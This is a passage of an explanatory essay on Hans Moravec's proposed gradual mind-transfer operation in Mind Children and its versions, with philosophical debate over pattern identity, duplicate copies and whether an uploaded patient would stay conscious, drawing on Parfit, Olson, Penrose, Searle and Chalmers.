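# Moravec's mind transfer operation and the pattern-identity theory in Mind Children

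## The operation and how Moravec developed it, 1978 to 1988

Mind uploading means moving or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Nobody has done it. One of the best-known proposals comes from Hans Moravec, an Austrian-born Canadian roboticist who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), a book about the future of robots, Moravec described a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain, portion by portion, with a computer simulation. He called this transmigration; others call it the Moravec transfer. In his account, the patient stays awake throughout and ends up alive in a robot body.

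Three easily confused questions determine whether that is right: could a simulation match the brain tissue it replaces, would consciousness last through the replacement, and is the person at the end the patient or somebody new?

### Why Moravec wanted it

In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), Moravec wrote that readers were welcome to treat the operation as a thought experiment, but that he considered it a real and very desirable prospect.

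His reason was competition from machines, which he expected to match human intelligence within decades and then surpass it. His own robots were still poor. He told Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired interview, that he spent most of the 1970s trying to get a robot across a room, and the one that finally managed it (three times out of four) took five hours to travel 90 feet. Moravec blamed the computers, which he thought were up to a million times too slow for the job, but computers were getting cheaper very quickly. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he wrote that humans "will simply be outclassed" by thinking machines, which would cost less than people to make and maintain, work well in space, and improve their own designs.

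He did not think this was a tragedy, since the machines would carry on human culture. But he suggested that "the egomaniacs among us" join the machines.

Moravec considered two easier ways of keeping up and rejected both. Genetic engineering could produce better humans, but they would still consist of protein, which tolerates only a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and their neurons would still be slow. A brain transplant into a manufactured body, which he discussed in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), would replace the body but leave the patient with the same limited brain. He concluded that the mind had to leave the brain as well. In a passage of the book reproduced on organism.earth, he also complained about ordinary death: "Too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us."

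### The operation in the book

A neuron is a cell that combines signals from other cells and, if the total is strong enough, sends an electrical pulse along a fiber to further cells. A program simulates a piece of brain tissue by taking the signals that arrive at the tissue and computing, on time, the signals the tissue would have sent out. Such a program is called a functional duplicate of the tissue, and it need not copy everything that happens inside. Moravec estimated that simulating a whole brain would take 10 trillion computer instructions per second.

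Moravec adapted an article, *After Life* (1989), from *Mind Children*, and it describes the operation step by step. Leithauser's *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), a review in The New Yorker, and the physicist Roger Penrose's review in The New York Review of Books both quote the book at length. Their quotations match the article almost word for word from the pushbutton trial onward. For the earlier steps, this report takes its details of the instruments and the display screen from the article.

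The patient is awake, and the skull is anesthetized but the brain is not. Nearby is a computer powerful enough to run a human mind, with no program loaded. The robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. A cable connects the hand to the computer. Magnetic resonance measurements produce a three-dimensional chemical map of the first few millimeters of tissue, while arrays of antennas pick up the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these readings and a general knowledge of how human brains work to write a program that models the uppermost layer, then starts it running in a small part of the computer.

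So far the program has no effect on the patient. The hand sends it copies of the inputs the living layer receives, and the surgeon and the patient compare its outputs with the tissue's. A screen highlights any discrepancies. The surgeon adjusts the program until the match is "nearly perfect."

The patient then gets a button that activates electrodes in the surgeon's hand. While the button is pressed, the electrodes inject the simulation's outputs where the layer normally signals to the rest of the brain, overriding the normal activity of nearby neurons. Releasing the button returns control to the tissue. According to Moravec, the patient "should experience no difference" when repeatedly pressing and releasing it.

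The button tests whether the simulation's outputs can replace the tissue's outputs in a working brain, and whether the patient reports feeling any different. These tests are not fully independent, because the patient makes the report with a brain that is receiving the simulation's outputs. If those outputs match the tissue's well enough, the patient will report no difference, whatever else may have changed. Penrose's doubt about whether the patient would stay conscious starts from roughly this point. A short trial also cannot show whether the simulation would keep learning and changing over the years as the tissue would have.

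Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The original layer is still alive and reacting to inputs, but its output no longer has any effect. Tiny manipulators on the hand then cut the cells away, and a suction device removes them.

The hand sinks a fraction of a millimeter and the surgeon starts on the next layer. The second simulation exchanges signals with the first and with the remaining living brain. I think the checks in any such procedure get weaker with each layer, because earlier simulations supply part of the input to the living tissue that serves as the standard. A small error in the first layer would shift both sides of the later comparisons, so nobody would see it on the screen.

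At the end the skull is empty and the hand rests deep in the brainstem, the only link between the simulated brain and the old body. When the surgeon lifts the hand out, the body goes into spasms and dies. In the article, the patient then experiences a moment of quiet and dark before the computer's connection switches to a new robot body in the style, color and material the patient has chosen.

### Earlier versions

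Moravec had the idea before he wrote *Mind Children*. Platt reports that when a fellow high school student insisted no machine could be truly human, Moravec proposed replacing human neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same work, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear.

The operation first appears in *Today's Computers*. That essay is dated July 21, 1976, but it is also marked "this version 1978" and mentions a chess tournament of March 1977, so 1978 is the safer date for the text. *The Endless Frontier* describes nearly the same operation with a different ending, and Moravec reused most of its wording in 1986.

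| | 1978 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit replaced | Clump of about 100 neurons | Clump of about 100 neurons | Thin layer of tissue |
| Scanning method | Neutron tomography and radio encephalography; *The Endless Frontier* adds ultrasonic radar | Magnetic resonance holography, radio encephalography, ultrasonic radar | Magnetic resonance, with magnetic and electric antennas (details from the 1989 article) |
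| Connection | Fine wires, with relays around the clump | Fine connections, with relays around the clump | Electrodes in the surgeon's hand, which override nearby neurons |
| Fate of the body | *Today's Computers*: new senses and muscles replace the old ones. *The Endless Frontier*: disconnection, then a new body | Disconnection, then a new body | Death in spasms when the hand withdraws, then a new body |

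None of the published versions of the Moravec transfer has the surgeon working neuron by neuron, although summaries often describe it that way and the description does fit the high school argument. Even Platt, who mentions slices, has the surgeon simulate every neuron in each one, whereas Moravec asks only for a program that models how the layer behaves. In the early texts the surgeon sometimes also merges several clump simulations into one more efficient program, after which there may be nothing in the computer that corresponds to a particular neuron.

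The size of the unit also changes what the patient is testing. Moravec's 1978 figure of 40 billion neurons, divided into clumps of 100, gives 400 million clumps. Pressing the button once per second, the patient would need more than twelve years to test them all. Layers a few tenths of a millimeter thick might reduce this to some hundreds of rounds, but each press would then switch over roughly a hundred million neurons. The book's operation still replaces a working brain gradually, one part after another, but in far larger steps than the usual summary suggests.

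The computer scientist John McCarthy, who had supervised Moravec's doctorate, read the manuscript for Harvard University Press. His *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) recommended publication, complained that Moravec did not sufficiently acknowledge the wishful thinking in his ideas for very small computers, and suggested expanding the chapter called "What am I?"

### Other routes out of the brain

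Moravec did not insist on surgery. In 1986 he offered three alternatives "for the squeamish."

The quickest method of mind transfer is to scan the whole brain at once and build a new person from the record. This scan-and-copy method leaves the original patient alive. Moravec knew that many people would call the result a mere copy, and answered that a person is a pattern that can survive in more than one place.

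A slower alternative needs no operation and involves little examination of the brain. The customer wears a small computer, perhaps built like a pair of glasses, for most of a lifetime. It starts with a general model of human mentality, the wearer's genetic makeup and some biographical facts. It then watches and listens, possibly monitors brainwaves as well, and learns to predict what the wearer will do. In time it can fool the wearer's friends on the telephone. When the wearer dies, the computer is put into a mechanical body and takes over the wearer's life. The evidence for a successful transfer is almost entirely outward behavior, which is much less than the surgeon has. Penrose objected to inferring that a machine has a person's identity because it has gathered masses of information about that person.

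The third alternative uses the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons have cut it to treat epilepsy, and Moravec was struck by how little the patients seemed to lose. He proposed cutting it and connecting both ends to a computer. At first the computer would only relay and monitor messages between the halves. Later, having learned how the two halves think, it would add messages of its own, and as the brain failed with age it would take over the lost functions. The method would work only if the traffic between the halves revealed enough about what goes on inside them. Moravec hoped it would because the callosum has fibers running to every part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, on each side. Leithauser also quotes the book's description of this method.

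He later described a way to avoid the cut. In *Souls in Silicon* (1993), written with the science fiction author Frederik Pohl, technicians slide a fine comb between the callosum's half a billion fibers. The comb has about 100,000 tines with 100,000 connections on each, or about twenty per fiber, and the procedure takes eight hours.

### Life after the transfer

Whichever route the patient takes, Moravec expects them to benefit at once. During the operation, the surgeon has to keep the computer's speed control on "slow" so that the simulations stay in step with the living tissue. Once the tissue is gone, the patient can turn up the speed and think a thousand times faster, which would give them time to research whether to catch a falling cup.

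Moravec saw that this might be unbearable. He expected patients to delay the onset of boredom as one of the first changes to their own programs. They would then need more memory, since at that speed a month would feel like most of a century.

A mind that runs as a program can also be stored. If an accident destroys the machine, a blank computer can load the latest backup, and the patient loses only the experiences since the recording. With enough copies in enough places, Moravec thought, permanent death would become very unlikely. The program can also travel by laser from one planet to another. He imagined a field trip to a neutron star in a robot built of neutron matter, where thought might run a million times faster than in a brain because nuclear reactions are that much quicker than chemical ones. The original can sleep until the traveler's memories return, or stay awake, which results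 in two versions of the patient with different memories of the same period.

Moravec's remedy for this is to merge the memories, with labels recording which body each event happened to. He then extends merging to different people, so that a patient could take in someone else's skill or recollection and leave the rest. He considers this a far better way to communicate than talking. No single mind could hold all of civilization's knowledge, though, and somebody else would usually have a better version of any given ability, so patients would keep swapping their own for other people's.

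Moravec writes that people who had the operation would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences. In 1978 he called this a "gradual erosion of individuality" and expected it to produce a powerful "community mind", perhaps including dolphins, elephants and whales. By 1989 he was describing fragments of minds that combine and separate, some for a long time and some only briefly. He does not seem to have minded this outcome, although he had offered the operation to people who could not bear to be left behind as individuals, and his own forecast implied that they would not remain individuals for long.

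## The argument for pattern identity and the problem of duplicates

Suppose the surgeon's simulation is perfect, and a robot leaves the operating room with the patient's memories, habits and jokes. Whether that robot is the patient is a question about numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing, rather than being exactly alike. Two coins from the same mint can match in every visible detail and still be two coins, while a woman of sixty is very unlike the girl she was at six but is the same person. The philosopher Eric Olson points out in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that a replica of the Rosetta Stone made today, correct to the last atom, would still not be the stone carved in the second century BC.

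If a is numerically identical to b, then whatever is true of a at any time is true of b at that time. Numerical identity is also transitive, so if a is b and a is c, then b is c.

Moravec imagined an objector who accepts that the transfer is possible and that the copy will behave as Moravec predicts. The objector still calls the copy a "self-deluded imposter" and says that destroying the original kills a person. Moravec named this position body identity, which defines a person by the stuff of the human body, so that only "continuity of body stuff" preserves anybody. His own position, pattern identity, defines a person as the pattern and the process going on in the head and body, whatever machinery supports them. He dismissed the rest as "mere jelly" and held that he would be preserved if the process were preserved.

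That definition is the same in the 1986 essay and on page 117 of *Mind Children*, but only the book supports it with an argument about atoms. The matter transmitter, the two receivers and the rewritten program all come from the essay.

### Replacing the atoms

The argument about atoms rests on ordinary biology. People eat and excrete, their dead cells are replaced, and even living cells keep rebuilding their parts. Shores's *Do Posthumanists Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* reports that Moravec reckoned that by midlife a body has replaced every atom it had at birth. Only the pattern lasts until death, "and only some of it at that." An article in Nautilus points out that if people were simply the matter they had in first grade, they would have ceased to exist some time ago.

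This is a good argument against anyone who thinks a person is a fixed set of atoms, but a believer in body identity can allow the body's matter to be replaced slowly. Olson holds that people are material things, probably animals, and that a material thing can change all its parts over time but not all at once. Human animals replace their matter gradually as they eat, so the biology fits Olson's view as well as it fits Moravec's.

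The argument can also be used against Moravec. An essay on The Anarchist Library observes that patterns change too, and that somebody who loses a thousand neurons to drug use obviously remains the same person. If a change of atoms shows that people are not their atoms, a change of pattern ought to show that they are not their patterns. Moravec could answer that the pattern may change gradually, but Olson says the same about matter. Choosing between the two views requires a case where the pattern continues and the matter does not.

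### The matter transmitter

Moravec takes his example, the matter transmitter, from science fiction. A fax machine scans a picture and sends a signal from which another machine makes a duplicate. A matter transmitter would do the same with solid objects. It would identify the atoms of a body and knock them out one at a time, and a distant receiver would assemble a duplicate from its own supply of atoms.

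Moravec himself raises the objection to traveling this way. If nobody turns on the receiver, the transmitter takes the traveler apart and the traveler dies. Switching on a machine somewhere else does not seem to change what happened in the transmitter, so a believer in body identity will call the transmitter an execution device. Moravec replies that the pattern moves without a break from the old body, through the beam, and into a new body at the destination: "At no instant was it (I) ever destroyed."

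The example does not prove either view, since each side can describe the same events consistently. But it reveals a difficulty in Moravec's definition of a person as a pattern and a process. The beam carries only the pattern, because a signal that encodes a brain does not think. If the traveler exists during the trip, the pattern alone must be enough for a person to exist. Moravec seems to accept this, because he also allows people to survive as recordings on tape.

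It is also doubtful that anything moves when a person is transmitted. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, recalls wondering as a child how a sheet of paper could travel down a telephone line and still be in his father's fax machine afterwards. The machine had only sent instructions for marking a different sheet. Goldwater concludes that a mind can travel by signal only if it is information, as a novel is, and not a particular object. A novel survives the burning of its manuscript if good copies exist, but a burned painting is lost however good the photographs of it are. Pattern identity requires people to be like novels, and the ability to transmit a person's pattern is no reason to think they are.

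### One message, many copies

Moravec argues for pattern identity by comparing himself to a sentence he typed, "I am not jelly." The sentence goes from his brain to the keyboard, through circuitry and wire, and into many printed books. He counts one message throughout, even if he types it again, whereas typing "I am not peanut butter" makes a second message. The message survives until the last written version is lost and nobody remembers enough to reconstruct it. In the essay, he claims that the "pattern and process" that is really him has the same properties. In the book's version, which The Anarchist Library quotes, he claims this only for the "pattern."

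The missing word may be an accident, but the analogy works much better without it, because a sentence has a pattern and no process. Olson argues that a pattern is a universal, something that many objects can have at once, like a color, and that universals do not really change. If somebody rearranges a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs change places, but squareness does not become circularity. People do change when they wake up, fall asleep or lose their tempers. Olson concludes that a person can be at most an instance of a pattern, and every physical object is an instance of some pattern.

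A process, unlike a pattern, can change, so Moravec might rely on the process half of his definition of a person. But a process happens at a particular time and place, so two performances of the same symphony are separate events. He needs a person to be both a pattern that can be in many places and a process that can think, and he never explains how one thing could be both.

Perhaps the pattern is the whole course of a life, which includes changes but does not itself change. If so, two copies who go on to live different lives have different patterns, even if they matched perfectly when they were made.

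### Moving and rewriting the program

The essay's other examples come from computing. Some supercomputer designs link a very large number of processors and let a running task move from one to another. A simulated mind on such a machine might run on entirely different hardware from one moment to the next without losing its train of thought. This is much like the replacement of atoms, only faster. The example supports the uncontroversial claim that a program does not depend on any particular processor, but it does not settle whether a person is a program.

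Moravec then goes much further. As a schoolboy, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss had to add the numbers from 1 to 100. He noticed that they form fifty pairs that each total 101, and multiplied to get 5,050. Software can speed up other programs similarly. Some of the most powerful methods mix a set of numbers so that each new number depends on all the old ones, and a single operation on a new number replaces many on the old ones.

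After a few such rewrites, an event in the original simulation might survive only as a correlation between events in distant processors at different times. Steps that make no difference in the long run might disappear. Moravec thinks the simulated person would remain intact because "Soul is in the mathematical equivalence."

Here Moravec gives up the original process as well as the original matter. Gauss got the right total without doing the ninety-nine additions that the teacher presumably had in mind, and the faster program likewise gets the same results by different steps. If a person is a process, and the faster program runs a different one, Moravec needs an argument that the person is still there. The rewriting has to preserve only the relation between inputs and outputs. He seems to have accepted this later. In a passage on organism.earth, he writes that even a human can be viewed as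 a compact encoding of a script with responses for every possible history of inputs. By that standard, an impossibly large table of stored answers could also be the patient.

### Two receivers

Suppose two receivers pick up the signal and two travelers step out. Ray Kurzweil, in *Who am I + What am I*, compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks, but he sees "a problem here also" because a good enough copy would share the pattern. Moravec does not think this is a problem. He holds that both travelers are you, and that the belief that one must be a mere copy is a habit from a world where each person had one body.

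Moravec then considers whether killing one of the duplicates would be murder. He argues that if someone kills one the instant they arrive, nobody has died, because the person still exists in the other body and can still do everything they might have done. If both live separate lives for a year first, the killer is "the murderer of a unique human being."

Call the original traveler O and the two arrivals A and B. Taken literally, Moravec's answers lead to a contradiction:

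1. O is A.
2. O is B.
3. Therefore, A is B.
4. A year later, somebody kills A, and B goes on living.
5. Therefore, A is not B, since one thing cannot be both dead and alive.

The problem of duplicates remains even if we say that A and B were one person at first and became two later. If they were one thing on arrival, everything that happened to A afterwards also happened to B. The problem also remains if we look only at the first instant, because A and B are already standing in different receivers.

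This is the branching problem, and Olson explains why it also casts doubt on whether the traveler survives a journey with only one receiver. The same thing happens inside each receiver whether or not the other is switched on. If stepping out of a receiver is not enough to make somebody the original traveler when there are two receivers, it is hard to see why it should be enough when there is only one.

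Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by adding the condition that the person who arrives is the traveler only if there is no other candidate. Olson finds this arbitrary, since your survival would depend on a machine elsewhere that has no effect on you. The condition also implies that if a scanner harmlessly copied your brain while you sat in a chair, you would cease to exist, because there would be two candidates and neither would be you. Martians could be doing this to any of us now without anyone noticing. Moravec does not add the condition, and could not do so while saying that both travelers are you.

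### Does anybody survive a year?

Moravec writes that as soon as an instance of a "person message" has evolved for a while, "it becomes a different person." He thinks that saying how long this takes is about as hard as saying when a fetus becomes a person.

The rule is not limited to copies. Somebody who stays at home for a year also evolves, forgetting things, learning things and perhaps changing their mind. If a year of change makes A a different person from O, it should do the same to anybody, and then nobody has ever survived a year. Moravec's own patients could become different people within a day, because with the speed control set to a thousand times normal, they would live through a year in less than nine hours.

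The contradiction returns if Moravec says that the rule only separates the copies from each other and that each is still the original traveler.

At times Moravec seems willing to accept the harsher result. He describes an old backup tape as containing "a slightly different person", and near the end of the essay he says we can interpret all development as "incremental death and new birth." On this view, ordinary death is only more abrupt. The view is consistent, but it weakens the case for the operation. The patient wanted to see the future, and on this view they would not survive to see next year even without the operation.

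### Parfit's reply and Walker's

The British philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a solution to the problem of duplicates in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his version of the transmitter, a machine on Earth records a traveler's cells and destroys the body, and another machine on Mars builds a replica. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, and that one person can have this continuity with two successors. He concluded that we should stop asking whether the replica is numerically the same person.

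So O is neither A nor B, but each of them gives O nearly everything worth wanting from survival. The contradiction disappears because its first two lines are false. Ordinary people survive the year because each day's memories and plans overlap with the next day's. Parfit can also explain Moravec's judgments about killing. If A dies at once, B carries on almost everything that A had. If A dies after a year, a year of experiences that B never had is lost, along with everything A was about to do. The loss grows gradually, so one person need not become two at any particular moment.

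If Moravec accepted Parfit's view, he would have to withdraw "I am preserved." A patient who wants to wake up in the robot, and not merely to have an excellent successor, may feel that Parfit has changed the subject. Parfit admitted that he still had some doubt that he would survive teletransportation.

The philosopher Mark Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, keeps the word "identity" but gives it two senses, based on the distinction between types and tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, the page contains twenty tokens of one type. Walker thinks a person is both a type and a token. A and B are different tokens of the same type, and O, the original token, is gone. There is no contradiction, because O is the same as A and B in type but not in token.

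Walker supports this with a story about helpful aliens. You will have a massive stroke within twelve hours, and the aliens can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one body can survive. Most people Walker asked would choose the replica, even though most of the students and friends he asked would refuse to enter Parfit's machine. Walker explains that losing the token is a real loss, but one that people may accept to avoid brain damage and not to avoid a few weeks on a spaceship. These were informal conversations. A believer in body identity can also say that people were choosing a good replacement rather than survival.

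Moravec's message analogy is clearly about types, as is his remark that "You are not dead until the last copy is erased." But he also says that a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original. Walker disagrees, arguing that killing A at the moment of arrival destroys something of value, even if B is standing next door.

Types also cannot explain why Moravec calls the killing murder. If a type is broad enough that a person stays the same type through an ordinary year, then A and B both still belong to it a year after the trip, and the type survives in B when A is killed. If a type is so narrow that a year's experience creates a new one, then nobody stays the same type for a year. Moravec's words fit Walker's types best, but his judgments about killing fit Parfit's view better. He could keep those judgments only by giving up the claim that both travelers are numerically the original.

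Olson thinks a different theory may be the best defense of uploading. It treats a person as extended in time, so that their existence last Tuesday is a part of them in much the way a foot is. Two people could then share their early parts and separate at the receivers. But the theory implies that far too many objects exist. One would consist of you until midnight and your computer afterwards, even with no transfer of any kind. Goldwater says there would also be an object made of Napoleon's life and the International Space Station, but that this does not mean Napoleon became a space station.

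### A mind without a machine

Critics often accuse advocates of uploading of believing in souls. The physicist Mark Gubrud argues that "pattern" plays the same role as "soul" in *Mind Children*, since it names the thing that leaves the brain and carries the person with it. He also reports a similar charge by the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, who objected, in a talk covered by The New Atlantis (2010), to speaking of the mind as an object inside the brain that could be moved elsewhere.

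Moravec had already accepted much of this. He called his essay *Dualism Through Reductionism*, dualism being the view that mind and body are distinct. He uses the word "soul" in the essay, although Gubrud wrote that he does not use it. He holds that interacting matter produces the mind entirely, but that the ability to copy the mind gives it "an independence and an identity apart from its machinery." Shores quotes a nearly identical sentence from the book.

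A mind that does not depend on any particular machine still needs some machine. A novel can outlast every copy now on the shelves, but only if somebody prints another. Gubrud makes a similar point about information, which, as far as we know, does not exist without something physical to carry it.

Moravec asks whether a mind that is "ultimately a mathematical abstraction" needs hardware at all. He imagines a book that contains a complete description of a person. A superintelligent reader could work out what that person would do and feel next, perhaps skipping the boring parts or reasoning backwards from a chosen ending. Moravec counts the person's feelings as part of the simulation, so life in the reader's thoughts would be as real to the person as life anywhere else. He then considers the book without a reader. If the description already determines everything that follows, the person's future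 experiences are implicit in it, and they may feel the same to the person whether or not anyone works them out.

The last step is the weakest. A recipe determines what a cake will be like, but the cake does not exist until someone bakes it. To get from "the description settles what this person would feel" to "this person feels it", Moravec would need to show that experiences can exist without happening. He wrote that he did not think the idea was mere sophistry, but that he was not prepared to take it further for now.

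Moravec later took the idea further. In another passage on organism.earth, he says that the conscious inhabitants of simulations live their lives whether or not outsiders can view them, and that such inhabitants "can be implemented in any way at all." If the mathematics alone is enough for conscious experience, the patient has no reason to have the operation, because every experience the computer could provide would exist without it.

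## Whether the patient would stay conscious: the replies of 1989 to 1999

A theory of identity is little use to the patient if the robot isn't conscious. Moravec assumed that a simulation with the right signals would be conscious, and his first reviewers noticed that he said little to defend this assumption.

Leithauser found an example in the book's plans for robot control programs. Moravec proposes calling a robot's success messages "pleasure" and its danger messages "pain", so that a large robot that gets pain messages near people will become shy of them. He soon drops the quotation marks and writes as if robots and people felt the same thing. Leithauser thought most experts would probably side with Moravec, but that it was unwise to pass over the dispute about whether the mind is just a kind of machine. He described the dispute as one over whether any human activity is permanently beyond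 machines, but a robot might be able to do everything people do and still feel nothing.

Penrose, in his review for The New York Review of Books, distinguished what a machine can do from whether it is conscious. According to strong AI, the right computation is enough for a conscious mind, whether a brain, a computer or a system of cogs carries it out. The philosopher John Searle accepts that a computer could in principle simulate a brain and control a robot just as a person would, but denies that the simulation would be conscious. Penrose holds that conscious thought involves something no computation can reproduce, so a computer could not even simulate it adequately. He complained that Moravec took strong AI almost for granted and never mentioned that it was controversial.

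### Penrose's two objections

Penrose found the operation horrific. He wrote that the workings of the cortex are subtle and that a patient might well not notice the loss of a small part of it. As the surgeon removed more, less of the patient would remain to notice anything, and "his awareness would thus pass away", regardless of what the computer did afterwards.

He is describing a brain that loses parts, whereas Moravec's surgeon also replaces their outputs, which makes a silent loss even harder to detect. Someone with ordinary brain damage may stumble or fail to find a word, but the remaining tissue of Moravec's patient keeps receiving the signals it would have received without the surgery.

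If Penrose is right that no computation can match a conscious brain, the operation would go differently. The surgeon would reach a layer whose program kept giving the wrong outputs, and no adjustment would clear the discrepancies from the screen. A careful surgeon would stop there, with the patient still conscious. A perfectly matched transfer would be impossible, so nobody could lose consciousness during one without any outward sign.

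A short trial might not reveal the problem, however. For any finite record of inputs and outputs, there is a program that reproduces it, if only by storing it as a table, so a few minutes of matching signals would not rule out a noncomputational ingredient. Penrose expects computers to lack genuine understanding and insight, so the failure might appear only later, when the robot could not solve a problem that the patient could have solved.

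Penrose also questioned Moravec's suggestion that the sensory and motor parts of the brain may have a million times the effective computing power of the conscious part. He asked why such a tiny fraction should produce awareness when the rest does not. If consciousness does depend on such a small part of the brain, the patient in Moravec's operation could approve nearly every layer before the surgeon reached the one responsible for consciousness.

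### Searle's silicon chips

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle asks readers to imagine that their brains are deteriorating and they are going blind. Doctors restore their sight by plugging silicon chips into the visual cortex. As the deterioration spreads, the doctors add more chips until the skull contains nothing but silicon.

Searle describes three possible outcomes. In the first, the patient's experience continues. In the second, it shrinks while their behavior stays the same. When the doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that they are going blind, but hears their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." In the third, the patient stays fully conscious but gradually loses control of the body, until the doctors suggest unplugging the patient, whom they believe to be brain dead.

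Moravec's checks would detect the paralysis, because the program's outputs would differ from the tissue's, but not the shrinking of experience. A patient whose sight vanished while the button was down would want to let go, but the finger would receive the same signals as before.

Searle concludes that consciousness and behavior are independent. He thinks it empirically absurd that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons, but he does not think that only neurons can be conscious. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, answering a review from March 1990, he pointed out that airplanes do not need feathers to fly, but must overcome gravity as birds do. In his view, another material could produce consciousness if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's. Running a program is not enough, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer does not end a drought. By this standard,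 Moravec's patient is less likely to stay conscious than Searle's, because the chips in Searle's story might happen to have the right physical powers, while Moravec relies entirely on a program in a general-purpose computer.

The biologist John Maynard Smith, who had written the review, replied by asking what consciousness does depend on, if not what the units are made of or how they are arranged. Searle leaves this to neurobiology. He imagines researchers finding some feature of the brain whose removal always causes unconsciousness and whose return restores consciousness, and he mentions the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem, as a possible basis. In Moravec's operation, the surgeon would reach the brainstem last. In *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993), the philosopher Daniel Dennett called Searle's view of consciousness "highly idiosyncratic."

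Searle called the replacement story an old chestnut and did not know who had used it first. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had published a version in 1980, apparently independently of Moravec, to attack an earlier argument of Searle's. Pylyshyn argued that if circuits gradually replaced your brain cells, each doing its cell's job exactly, then on Searle's view you would go on talking as usual but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. He intended this as a criticism, but Searle more or less accepts it in his story of shrinking experience.

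### Chalmers's fading case

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tried to get beyond the exchange of intuitions. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules for how those states depend on one another and on inputs, and how outputs depend on the states. Chalmers argues that any two systems with the same functional organization have exactly the same kind of experience, provided the organization is described in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do. He calls this organizational invariance.

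Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that Robot, a silicon copy of his own organization, feels nothing. He then imagines a series of beings between himself and Robot, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip than the one before. All of them are at a noisy basketball game and remark on the bright red and yellow uniforms, but on this supposition the first has vivid experiences and the last has none.

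If experience vanished all at once somewhere in the series, a single neuron, or a few molecules if the steps were finer, would make the difference between a rich field of experience and none. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law of nature with a break like that.

If experience fades instead, somebody in the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red. Joe complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. He is conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost all of his experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because conscious beings who are thinking clearly can generally tell what their experience is like. When people fall asleep, their abilities fade along with their experience, but Joe can still tell every shade of red apart.

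Searle's patient knows they are going blind but cannot say so. Chalmers replies that this horrified thought has nowhere to occur. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would in a healthy brain, and Searle surely does not suppose that the chips are having the thought. This seems a good answer to Searle, who does not believe that thoughts can occur independently of the brain. Any loss of consciousness that did not show in the patient's behavior would have to be one the patient did not know about, which is closer to what Penrose feared.

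*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which criticizes the view that consciousness depends only on organization, presents the replacement argument as a simple induction. Replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so the patient stays conscious, and the same goes for every neuron after it. By similar reasoning, a heap of sand would still be a heap when only one grain was left. Chalmers argues differently. He allows that experience might decline by degrees, but objects to what this would imply about people like Joe.

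### The switch and the pushbutton

The fading case leaves open the possibility that Robot is conscious but sees blue where Chalmers sees red. To rule this out, Chalmers imagines replacing the brain a tenth at a time. Nobody could get from red to blue in ten steps that were all too small to notice, so two neighbors in the series must have noticeably different experiences even though their brains differ by only a tenth. He then imagines that the silicon circuit responsible for the difference is installed in his own head as a backup, with a switch.

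When he flips the switch, the apple on his desk turns from red to blue, and when he flips it back, the apple turns red again. His qualia "dance", but he notices nothing, because his organization is the same as if he had left the switch alone. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case, since the change is sudden and he is paying full attention. He adds that if this were possible, it might be happening to all of us now, because the molecules in a brain change constantly while its parts keep doing the same jobs.

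The device closely resembles Moravec's pushbutton. Moravec offers the patient's report as reassurance, but Chalmers writes that there is no point in performing the experiment because we already know what the subject will say. He also writes that the report would be evidence that is hard to dispute. The two claims are difficult to reconcile, since a report that is bound to stay the same cannot favor either view. Chalmers's argument depends on how believable an unnoticed change would be, which we can consider without surgery.

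The pushbutton is also a weaker test than the switch. Chalmers admits that his argument cannot exclude very small changes, such as a shift to the next shade of red. Moravec's patient compares only one layer at a time. Experience could change slightly with every layer, and with the old tissue gone, the patient could never switch back to compare the final experience with the original. Chalmers points out that color vision may depend largely on one small area, so a small replacement might still cause a large change. That would strengthen the pushbutton test only if the surgeon happened to replace most of such an area at once.

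Another difficulty is that the switching argument does not directly cover a patient who starts thinking a thousand times faster, because circuits that run at very different speeds cannot take over from each other in a working brain. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to alter experience.

### What counts as a duplicate

Chalmers's arguments apply only to perfect functional duplicates. If neurons do something that no chip can do, he says, silicon duplicates are impossible and his principle does not apply to silicon. Penrose could therefore accept Chalmers's arguments and still expect the operation to fail.

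Moravec's programs probably do not meet the standard, because his electrodes return only current and electromagnetic pulses, while neurons also affect their neighbors chemically. Chalmers's chips take in and return both chemical and electrical signals.

The programs may also differ internally. Chalmers usually imagines copying the brain neuron by neuron, though he allows that a coarser level might do, while Moravec asks only for the right outputs from a whole layer. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), which defends the possibility of conscious simulations, holds that a match at a system's boundary is not enough and that the right structure must also operate inside the machine. A program that reached a layer's outputs by a shortcut would apparently fail this test, and so might Moravec's plan to rewrite the whole mind in a faster form. The paper also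 holds that critics who think quantum effects or continuous chemistry matter to consciousness must specify what the simulation leaves out, so that a better simulation can include it.

### Being wrong about one's own experience

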